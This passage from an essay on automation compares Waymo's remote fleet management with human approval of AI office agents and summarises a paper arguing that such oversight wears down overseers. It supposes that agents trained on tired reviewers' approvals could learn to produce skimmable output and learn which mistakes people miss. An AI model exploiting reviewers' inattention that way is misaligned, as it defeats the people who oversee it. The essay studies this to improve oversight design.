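Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, it resembles a bad takeover. Waymo's managers were supervising a fleet that normally ran itself, and they had to recognise a rare situation and decide to stop the service, which took them almost an hour after the requests surged. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to tell all its cars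 that an area has no power, so that they send fewer requests. An engineer could fairly say that these changes complete the system.

Bainbridge's irony no longer applies to the person in the car. Nobody has to watch the road for hours and then grab the wheel, and no remote agent could do it in time. A smaller version of the problem now affects other people. Seventy agents who answer questions all day probably stay in practice at answering them, but they and their managers get very little practice at handling a citywide emergency. Firefighters ended up with some of the work the automation couldn't do, though they had never agreed to do it.

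The next generation of agents may have a harder time. Today's agents must hold a driving licence, and they know what a school bus or a dark junction looks like from the driver's seat. Waymo also says its incident managers have more than 100 years of combined experience in public safety, which they must have gained mostly in other jobs. If driverless cars become so common that few people learn to drive, future agents will have to learn about roads in some other way. Bainbridge reported the same concern about automatic plants.

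### AI agents at the office

AI agents that write software or handle office work are partway through the same change, and many still ask a person to approve their actions. In August 2026 Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement undermines itself because "oversight degrades the overseer".

They first argue that an agent may produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and that the person who has to check them is usually also the person who wants the work finished. After enough requests, people approve without looking closely. Because the agent does the work, people's own skills also fade or never develop.

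Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that a chemical plant does not have. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If a tired person approves whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next person even less careful. An agent might also learn which mistakes people tend to miss.

They present this loop as a possibility and have no measurements of it in a working system. With their slogan, they also blame oversight for harm that comes largely from no longer doing the task. A programmer who closely reads and tests an agent's code still practises some of the skills that matter, as did the students who asked an AI for explanations. The remedies they propose fit this reading, since they would have people record their own decision before seeing the agent's, do some tasks without AI, and face planted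 errors that test their attention.

The opposing view is that better agents will need less oversight, and that agents can check one another without getting tired. The experiments in which people made a better AI's results worse support this view for ordinary tasks. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of it, since they recommend automatic checks and mention "guardian agents" that would watch for signs of failing oversight. But they doubt that technical progress will make human oversight obsolete, which they say would require advances nobody has demonstrated. They also say failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs.

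The first of these points gets weaker as agents improve, but the second does not, because no amount of ability makes one answer correct when two managers want incompatible things. The second point is a reason for people to settle what they want, but not to inspect every step.

Agents check each other's work best when they make different mistakes. Suppose one agent makes 20 errors and a second catches 90% of them, leaving 2. If 6 of the 20 come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the checker misses all 6, plus about 1.4 of the other 14. That leaves about 7.4 errors, nearly four times as many. Two copies of one model may share many misunderstandings. A company could measure this by planting errors for the checker to find, as it would to test a person.

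The other assumption is that somebody can undo the damage. An agent that edits a copy of a program has a safe state, because it can stop and leave the original alone, but one that can delete a live database or send money may have no safe state once it has acted. So a company could reasonably let agents work unsupervised on anything it can reverse, and require a person's approval, or at least a delay, before the few actions it can't. People would then have fewer actions to approve, and might consider each more carefully.

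Even then the company would know less about its agents than Waymo knows about its cars. The case for removing drivers relies on decades of police records of how often people crash, but few offices record how often their staff pay the wrong invoice.

### The drivers

Even if these problems were solved and the machines never failed, Vonnegut's objection would still apply. According to Hubbard, Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. If a full-time driver gives 400 rides a month, that many rides would take about 3,800 drivers, though some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or taken a bus.

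The California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence, citing a "growing list of red flags" about safety. Waymo could in principle fix everything on the list, but that would make the drivers easier to replace. The complaint in the Ghost Shirt letter, that nobody asks the people whom machines displace, would still apply to them.

Keeping the drivers would also do harm. On Waymo's figures, average drivers would have had about 55 more serious crashes over the same 271 million miles. Most people would probably not accept that many crashes to preserve a job, but they would still have to say what the drivers should do instead. In Ilium, displaced workers were sent to the Reeks and Wrecks.
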